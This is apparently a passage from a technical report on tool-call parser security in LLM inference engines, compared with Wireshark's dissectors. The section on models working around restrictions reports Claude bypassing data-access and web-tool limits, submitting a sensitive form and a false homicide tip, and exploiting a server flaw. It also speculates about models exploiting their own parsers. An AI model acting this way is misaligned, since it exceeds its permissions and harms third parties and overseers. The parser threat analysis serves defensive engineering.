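David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent would then lose access to sensitive tools while reading email from strangers. This limits the harm from valid calls but does little about parser flaws, because the engine's parser normally runs with the same permissions no matter who wrote the email. An operator who wants protection from both needs to restrict the tools and sandbox the parser.

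### Malformed calls with no attacker

Tool-call parsers often receive malformed input, though they may rarely receive input crafted by an attacker. vLLM's maintainers warn that the smaller Llama models "frequently fail" to write tool calls in the correct format, and that Llama models can write a list as a string. They also report degraded tool calls from the Hermes 2 Theta models and attribute the problem to a step in which the developers merged models.

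Sometimes it is unclear whether the model or the parser is at fault. In *Tool call issue with GLM-4.5-Air*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user describes connecting that model to the coding program Claude Code. Ordinary conversation worked, but when the model tried to use a to-do list tool, vLLM's parser reported an error in handling the streamed call. This happened during routine use, with no attacker involved.

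Other calls parse correctly but are still wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, has a category for calls that don't comply with a tool's specification. They may lack a required argument, give an argument the wrong type, combine incompatible arguments, or name a tool that doesn't exist. The study checks each call against the tool's description and response, and counts a run as faulty if any call fails. A harness could check a call against the description before running it, but it would not yet have the response.

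These accidents matter for security mainly as informal fuzzing. If an engine handles a million tool calls a day and one in ten thousand is malformed, its parser receives a hundred malformed calls a day. Over a few months, those calls would probably reveal any crash or error that common mistakes can cause.

They are much less likely to reveal a flaw that depends on unusual text. The faulty step in the Qwen3-Coder parser gave correct results for ordinary values, so users who sent only those had no reason to suspect a problem. A parser can run for months without trouble and still be unsafe when given hostile text.

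Frequent mistakes also encourage maintainers to write lenient parsers. If a model often omits a closing tag, users will want the parser to accept the call anyway, even though ordinary text might then trigger an action.

### Models that work around restrictions

A model can also cause harm while trying to finish its own task, even if no one has planted instructions for it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, worked around restrictions on data access or limits in its web tool, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic reports that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

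Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one incident in more detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia.

This illustrates the danger that the third view emphasises. A false tip can fill in every field of a form in the correct format, so a parser would not reject it. Preventing it would have required a rule about what the model could do on real websites, such as a requirement to ask a person before submitting any form.

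According to the third view, crafted text is unlikely partly because an attacker controls the output only indirectly. The cases in which Claude used a software flaw fit this view less well, because the model itself writes every token. If a model will use a flaw in someone else's server to continue its task, it might also use a flaw in the parser that processes its own output, especially if it has seen the source code of a public engine such as vLLM. This is speculative, since none of Anthropic's four categories concerns a tool-call parser. Still, it gives engine developers a reason not to assume that a parser is safe just because outsiders can't easily reach it.

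### Who chooses the parser

A packet's sender can steer it to a particular dissector through the port number or the rest of the packet's contents. A heuristic dissector checks whether some of the bytes appear to belong to its protocol, which is useful when the protocol has no fixed port. According to a Wireshark README in Progress Linux's archive, 236 source files contained code for registering heuristic dissectors in December 2021. Each heuristic test is also a small parser of untrusted input, and the README's sample code starts by checking that the packet contains the bytes the test needs.

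An operator of vLLM normally selects one tool-call parser by name when starting the server, and the model's output normally can't change that selection. The *tool parsers* page of vLLM's code reference includes a table that matches each name to the module containing the parser. NVIDIA's *Tool call parsing* describes a similar arrangement for Dynamo, in which the operator names a parser when launching the process that runs the model.

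This difference can have a large effect on risk. Suppose an engine comes with 30 parsers, roughly as many as vLLM, and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. The 5 per cent is only an illustration. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one parser has a serious flaw is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If the input could select any of the 30 parsers, there would be a 79 per cent chance that an attacker could reach at least one serious flaw. With only one parser loaded, the chance is 5 per cent. Wireshark has so many dissectors that the risk would be high even if each one were very good. With 3,000 dissectors, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 95 per cent.

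The flaws probably aren't independent, because people who write parsers share code and tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that at least one of the 30 parsers has a serious flaw would then be lower than 79 per cent, and it would fall to 5 per cent in the extreme case where either all of them have one or none do. The expected number of flawed parsers would still be 1.5, so a collection with any flawed parsers would have more of them on average.

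Loading one parser protects an individual server, but many deployments together still use many parsers. Suppose there are 1,000 installations, and the operators who load a single parser are spread evenly across the 30. With independent flaws, the results are:

| | Input can select any of 30 parsers | Each operator loads one of 30 parsers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular installation is exposed | 79% | 5% |
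| Average number of exposed installations | 785 | 50 |
| Chance that at least one installation is exposed | 79% | 79% |

The last row matters to attackers who don't mind which server they break into, since they can look for one that uses a flawed parser. It also matters to vLLM's maintainers, who have to secure every parser they distribute even though each operator uses only one. Real operators aren't spread evenly across the parsers, so a flaw in one parser could expose far more than a thirtieth of all servers if its model is popular, or almost none if its model is obscure.

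An attacker can sometimes choose the parser. If a company offers 30 models, a customer who picks a model may also be choosing its parser. A single parser can also have separate parts for different forms of text. In vLLM's lenient parser for the xLAM models, for example, the form of the model's text determines which part handles it.

The 5 per cent figure also covers only the tool-call parser. The same reply may pass through a reasoning parser, the harness's JSON parser and whatever parser a tool uses. An operator who loads one tool-call parser has a much smaller attack surface than a Wireshark user, but it includes more than that one parser.

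### What security guidance recommends

Security guidance generally treats model output as untrusted, whether or not anyone has shown that an attacker can control it precisely. OWASP tells developers to treat the model "as any other user" and to validate its responses before they reach other functions. For databases, it recommends parameterised queries, so that text from a model can't change the structure of a command. Its first example of improper output handling is passing a model's text directly to a system shell or to a function such as `eval()`, the mistake vLLM and Xinference made in their parsers.

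The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection* advises organisations to train users and staff to treat AI output as untrusted. It also warns that an attacker may try to make a model call its tools with unsafe arguments, for example to retrieve and share every customer record.

David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The most important protections are then deterministic, meaning that ordinary code, rather than a model, enforces fixed limits. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

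Most of this advice concerns what software does with a call after parsing it. A harness developer who follows all of it can still be exposed to a flaw in the engine, because the engine parses the model's text before the harness can validate anything. Engine maintainers would have to apply OWASP's rule to the parsing itself and write each parser as if a hostile user had typed its input.

David C also recommends keeping detailed logs. Attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may be an early warning. But some mismatched parsers fail silently. To notice an attack on one of those, an operator would also need to log the model's raw output, which David C suggests doing in some cases.

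## What redesigned parsers have fixed and what they cost

Wireshark's developers redesigned parts of their parser collection many years ago, and later advisories partly show what this achieved. Developers of AI inference software mostly started in late 2025 and 2026. Their results so far are mainly bug fixes and tests, and one study of an unwanted side effect.

### Generated dissectors and checked reads in Wireshark

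Wireshark generates many dissectors from ASN.1, a notation for describing messages independently of any programming language. A standard might define a record with a priority from 0 to 7 and a name of up to 32 characters. Separate encoding rules determine how the record becomes bytes. Under the Basic Encoding Rules, or BER, each item is encoded as a type, a length and a value.

Someone writing a BER dissector by hand has to write code that reads each length, checks it and works out where the next item starts. Wireshark's generator turns the ASN.1 definition into C code that calls shared functions to do this. Contributors don't write the arithmetic for each protocol, so they can't get it wrong in just some of them.

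The developers also generate the dissector for NCP, an old file-server protocol. They estimate in Wireshark's security notes that they could generate most dissectors, and possibly all. But they expect a generated dissector to be safe only if someone has reviewed both the generator and the code the dissector calls.

That condition mattered. Wireshark's *Reporting Security Problems* lists at least seven advisories for crashes in the BER code between 2015 and 2019. Three are titled "ASN.1 BER and related dissectors crash", presumably because other dissectors rely on the same functions. In 2026 the developers also published an advisory for a crash in the code for PER, a more compact set of encoding rules.

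Dissectors for individual protocols have failed too. The one for NCP had three advisories in 2016, and the one for NBAP, a mobile-network protocol with an ASN.1 definition, had four between 2015 and 2018. The advisory titles don't show whether the fault was in generated code or in the hand-written code around it.

The BER code's seven advisories are about 3 per cent of the 250 the project published in those five years, which is still a fairly good record for code that so many dissectors share. Fixing a shared function also repairs every dissector that calls it, whereas Esser's 2004 report covered overflows in eight separate dissectors. Until the function is fixed, however, an attacker may be able to reach the same flaw through several protocols.

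The tvbuff is a more modest redesign, since authors still write their dissectors by hand. The developers credit its checks with preventing many security holes, but those checks don't cover what a dissector does with a value after reading it.

Suppose a dissector reads a one-byte code of 200 and uses it to look up a name in a table with 16 entries. The tvbuff correctly allows the read because the byte is in the packet, but the lookup then goes far outside the table. A generated dissector would prevent this only if the protocol's definition limited the code to 16 values and the generator enforced the limit. Wireshark's developers have suggested extending the shared interface to make values safer to handle after they are read, but their notes list the status of that work as unknown.

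### One definition for parsing and generation in llama.cpp

By December 2025, llama.cpp had about 25 separate tool-call parsers in one large source file. On 24 December, ochafik (2025), in *[WIP] tool-call*, proposed moving all of them to a common system. The stated reasons were that the parsers had become hard to maintain and many parsing bugs were hard to reproduce and diagnose. The proposal doesn't mention security.

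The common system, which another developer, aldehir, had introduced, uses parsing expression grammars. With these grammars, the parser tries alternative rules in a fixed order and takes the first that fits. llama.cpp can use one definition to produce both the parser and the grammar that constrains what the model writes. The model should then be unable to write a call that the parser can't read, "modulo bugs", as ochafik puts it.

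The llama.cpp documentation describes some exceptions. A parser rule can require that certain text does not come next, but the generated grammar can't express this. For a tool's arguments, llama.cpp normally uses a separate converter to build the grammar from the tool's description, so the grammar and the parser may differ there. If the description allows any text, the converter could produce a grammar that lets an argument contain its own closing tag. The developers detect the most obvious case and use the parser's rule instead.

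ochafik's draft came with up to 126 tests across 21 formats. Each test puts pairs of unique markers into parts of a message, such as the tool's name and its arguments. It then cuts the message after every character, as if the model were still writing, and checks that the parser never loses text, changes its order or takes back something it has already reported.

The commits in the draft include an error of this kind. If one tool was named `special_function` and another `special_function_with_opt`, the new parser could report a call to the first while the model was still writing the name of the second. ochafik changed the parser to wait for the complete name.

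Using a common system didn't stop the same mistake from appearing in several formats. ochafik had to correct seven of the new parser modules because they accepted ordinary text before a tool call even when the caller had required a tool call. Fifteen modules also each needed a change to allow spaces or line breaks before a call. The shared system supplied the building blocks, but each module had its own rule for combining them.

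The shared code also had faults. The grammar generator had worked for formats with plain English markers, but it sometimes split characters in the markers that DeepSeek's models use, which include unusual characters that take several bytes each.

These errors may not have affected users, because the new parsers were in a draft and off by default. ochafik planned to keep the old parsers until the new ones were stable, then delete about 2,600 lines of old code. The draft had 28 new modules, and many of its commits credit Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. In 2004, Joerg Mayer expected a similar migration of Ethereal's much larger collection to take years. With AI tools, writing new parsers may be easier than testing them and supporting both sets during the migration.

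No parser can fully compensate for an ambiguous format. Some models put each argument between two text tags but have no way to mark a closing tag as part of the value. If a user asks the model to write documentation about that format, the value may contain a closing tag, and the parser will end the argument too early. ochafik called such formats "inherently fragile".

aldehir preferred to accept these failures instead of constraining the model more heavily, having noticed that heavy constraints made the coding model Devstral perform worse. Both developers thought the lasting solution was for model developers to add a reserved token or a rule for marking tags inside values.

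### Working out the format automatically

In the same discussion, a third developer, pwilkin, described a way to avoid writing most of the parsers. Every model comes with a chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. Software can run the template on a conversation that includes a call to `get_weather`, then on the same conversation without the call. Any extra text in the first result belongs to the call. The function's name and arguments are already known, so the rest of that text is the format's markup.

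pwilkin expected this to cover about 90 per cent of templates. ochafik objected that small models often depart from their own templates, and had needed to collect many real tool calls from Qwen 2.5 to find out what that model wrote in practice. A parser derived from the template would be correct for the official format and still miss some of those calls.

llama.cpp's developers adopted this autoparser. In April 2026 they merged a change by aldehir (2026), in *common : simplify autoparser tagged parser rules*, which also had to settle whether a model could write optional arguments in any order. The exceptions include Gemma 4, which has a dedicated parser.

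The new parser also rejected calls that began with an extra field from OpenAI's format, and when a parse failed, the user could receive an empty reply with no explanation. A later change, *chat*, made the parser accept the extra field, but only for templates where the developers' analysis indicated that it was needed. It also made failed parses return a clear error.

### Shared parsing layers in vLLM and Dynamo

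vLLM's maintainers took a different approach. At first almost all their models had separate parsers for reasoning and for tool calls, and the exception was vLLM's combined parser for MiniMax M2. In version 0.25.0, released in 2026, vLLM introduced a streaming parser engine that handles both. That release moved the Seed-OSS and DeepSeek V4 formats to the engine and added a parser for three versions of Kimi K2.

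For each format, a developer gives vLLM's engine a list of markers and a table of what to do when each one appears. In a simple format, the engine treats text as part of the reply until it reaches an opening marker, then reads a function's name. Another marker begins the arguments, and a closing marker returns the engine to ordinary text. The engine keeps track of its place as text arrives, so developers no longer have to write code in each parser to handle pieces of a streamed reply.

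This design should help with the slow patterns that affected vLLM's earlier parsers, because the engine doesn't need one complicated pattern to match an entire call. It can also recognise a marker by its token number instead of its spelling, so ordinary text that spells out the marker doesn't start a call. This works only if the model has a reserved token for the marker, and ochafik noted that many models don't have one.

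Some risk remains in the parts that differ by format. A format can have its own function for converting arguments, which is the step where the Qwen3-Coder parser ran text as code. Version 0.22.0 of vLLM had already moved the conversion code for MiniMax M2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Seed-OSS into one shared function, so reviewers can check one function for those three. The engine can reject calls to functions not listed in the request, but this check is off by default, so the harness has to do it.

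In November 2026, vLLM's directory of combined parsers contained 24 modules for particular models or model families, and vLLM still supported older parsers. The engine had changed the modules' contents more than it had reduced their number.

The maintainers were also writing some parsers twice. vLLM has a newer server front end in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, alongside the one in Python. They moved Seed-OSS to the Python engine in vLLM 0.25.0, then added another Seed-OSS parser to the Rust front end in 0.26.0. The next release added separate Python and Rust support for Kimi K3. Two implementations of a format can parse the same input differently, even when the same project maintains both.

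One module may eventually reduce this work by parsing replies with a response template that developers distribute with their model. A companion module derives constraints for tool calls from the same template. This is close to the shared format description that Rémi Louf favours. If other engines adopted the same template, supporting a new model might not require new parser code.

Shared code can also spread an error. On 20 May, a contributor submitted a fix to vLLM (2026) for replies in which the reasoning ended and a tool call began within the same piece of text. The fault was in shared streaming code, so it could affect any format that used it. Google's automated reviewer then warned that the fix might let some of the model's reasoning leak into later messages.

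NVIDIA's developers wrote Dynamo's parsers in Rust both for consistency between engines and to avoid a limit on how much Python code can run at once. Dynamo needed its own parsers anyway because it bypasses the engines' own servers to avoid repeating work, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* lists new or strengthened parsers for several formats, including those of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-4.7. For models without a Dynamo parser, NVIDIA's *Parser Configuration* says operators can switch to the Python parsers from vLLM or SGLang. It also has to explain which combinations of settings make sense, because the layer was added to the existing parsers and did not replace them.

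The new parsers don't all behave the same way either. When a model reaches its length limit halfway through a tool call, an engine-based parser in vLLM removes the unfinished markup from the reply, an older vLLM parser returns it as text, and Dynamo 1.3.0 tries to recover the call. Recovery is useful if only the closing tag is missing, but if the text stops partway through a file path, the recovered call could name a different file.

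Like ochafik, the developers of vLLM and Dynamo gave reasons other than security for their redesigns. vLLM's release notes for 0.25.0 list the engine under features, and none of the five security changes they list separately concerns tool-call parsing. The redesigned parsers may well be safer, but nobody set out to measure this, and the old parsers had too few advisories for a useful before-and-after comparison.

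### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls before a parser has to deal with them. Suppose `get_weather` accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its unit, and the model is about to write the unit. For simplicity, each word is one token:

| Next token | Probability without constraint | Probability with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| kelvin | 0.5 | 0 |
| fahrenheit | 0.3 | 0.6 |
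| celsius | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The engine checks the grammar, sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity and divides the remaining probability among the allowed ones. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*a*), summed over all *a* in *A*

For "fahrenheit" this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The engine repeats the process for every token.

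The resulting unit is valid but may not be the one the user wanted. If the user asked for kelvin, an unconstrained model would probably have written an invalid call, which the harness could have reported as an error. With constraints, the harness receives a valid request for the wrong unit and has no sign that anything is wrong.

The location can be any string, so the grammar accepts the name of a city, a misspelling or a database command. A developer could restrict the grammar to a list of permitted cities, but a complete list is rarely possible for arguments such as file paths or email text.

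These guarantees apply only when the engine's constraints are on. Even then, a reply can reach its length limit in the middle of a valid call, so the parser still has to handle incomplete text.

### How constraints stopped models from using tools

Constraining one part of a reply can also make another part impossible. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated this in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* after an AI agent at their company stopped calling its tools. The company had asked for final answers in a fixed JSON structure, called a schema, so that other software could read them.

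The researchers tested models with only tools, with only a schema, and with both. They used six open-weight models, one of them on both SGLang and vLLM, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini for comparison. Each model ran five rounds in each condition, with the same prompts and the same business tasks, such as checking whether a company was legitimate, that required outside information.

With tools alone, every model called a tool every time. With the schema added, none of the six open-weight models ever called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still did every time. Without tools, the open-weight models' answers always matched the schema, except for those of one model on vLLM, which matched it 80 per cent of the time.

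Telling the models to use tools made no difference, and neither did a setting that is supposed to require a tool call. The researchers also checked the raw output in case a parser had missed the calls, but it contained none.

The cause was in SGLang's code, which turned the schema into a grammar for the whole reply. Qwen's tool calls begin with an angle bracket, and the grammar didn't allow one anywhere a tool call could start, so the model could never write the opening tag. Further training, even with 6,000 examples, didn't help because SGLang applies the grammar after the model has scored the possible next tokens.

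Five rounds is a small sample, but a forbidden token has zero probability, so more rounds in the same setup would probably give the same result. The explanation is less certain for the models that don't use Qwen's format, because Li and colleagues examined only that format in detail, but any opening marker that isn't valid JSON would presumably cause the same problem.

The models often produced answers that looked usable. Some filled the required fields with empty lists, and one wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in a field about a buyer's background. Software that checked only the schema would have accepted these answers.

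Li and colleagues addressed the problem by running the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and the results of the tool calls. Tool use and schema compliance both reached 100 per cent, with five to eight tool calls per session. The drawback was the extra run, in which the model had to read all the tool results again.

A better grammar could avoid the extra run. As of November 2026, vLLM can build a grammar that allows either a tool call or an answer that follows the schema, so a model can call a tool in one turn and answer in the next. If vLLM can't build this grammar, it logs a warning and applies only the schema, which may bring the problem back.

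The name "constraint tax" comes from earlier work by Ray. Li and colleagues cite that work as finding that strict schemas improved the format of answers but could make them less accurate. That finding is closer to what aldehir noticed with Devstral. The loss of tool calls has a different cause, which is that the developers enforced a grammar that omitted something the model needed to write.

### How the remedies compare

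| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost | If the shared part has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Most memory corruption | Misread calls, and in Python also running text as code | Rewriting parsers or maintaining two sets | Little effect across formats, unless the parsers share a library |
| Generated parser | Forgotten checks in individual parsers | Errors in the definition and misuse of valid data | A definition for each format and a generator to maintain | Every generated parser may inherit it |
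| Shared engine | Repeated errors in streaming and finding boundaries | Errors in each format's settings and functions | Moving formats over while supporting the old parsers | Every format on the engine may fail |
| Constrained decoding | Malformed calls | Harmful or mistaken values | Extra work for each request, and possibly lost tool calls or worse answers | Valid calls may become impossible for many models |
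| Parsing once | Disagreement between later components | Errors in the first parse | Changing interfaces that pass arguments as text | Every later component receives the same wrong value |

A memory-safe language would help Wireshark's C dissectors most, and could also help llama.cpp's C++ parsers. vLLM's parsers are written in Python, which is already memory-safe, but Rust has other advantages for them. It has no equivalent of Python's `eval()`, and its most widely used regular-expression library avoids the backtracking that made some of vLLM's patterns slow.

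Generated parsers and shared engines are well suited to preventing mistakes that many authors repeat. Wireshark's BER code and vLLM's engine each handle a difficult task in one place, where experienced developers can review it. Neither helps much if the format is ambiguous or if a later step misuses a correctly parsed value.

Parsing once keeps two components from reading the same input differently, a problem the other remedies mostly don't address. vLLM already does part of this when it rewrites the arguments of a required call from the parsed result. If the model wrote `location` twice, only one value remains, so a safety filter and the tool can't choose different ones. But when the caller names the function, vLLM passes on text that still contains both values.

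A harness could go further and keep the structured data from then on, so that the permission check, the confirmation prompt and the tool itself all use the same values. If the engine's parser misread the call, the prompt would at least show the user the call that the harness was about to run. But the engine and the harness are often separate programs, and the usual interface between them carries arguments as text, so the harness still has to parse that text once.

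The risk in the last column of the table depends on how good the shared code is. Suppose an engine supports 24 formats with separate parsers, and each parser has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. On average, 1.2 formats would have a serious flaw. A fully shared parser with the same 5 per cent chance gives the same average, but a flaw would affect all 24 formats at once. If better review lowers the chance to 1 per cent, the average falls to 0.24 formats.

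These percentages are invented, but shared code usually gets more review and use than a parser for one obscure model, so some improvement is likely. A flaw in shared code would also be more useful to an attacker. Real designs fall between the two cases, because vLLM's engine still gives each format its own settings and sometimes its own conversion function.
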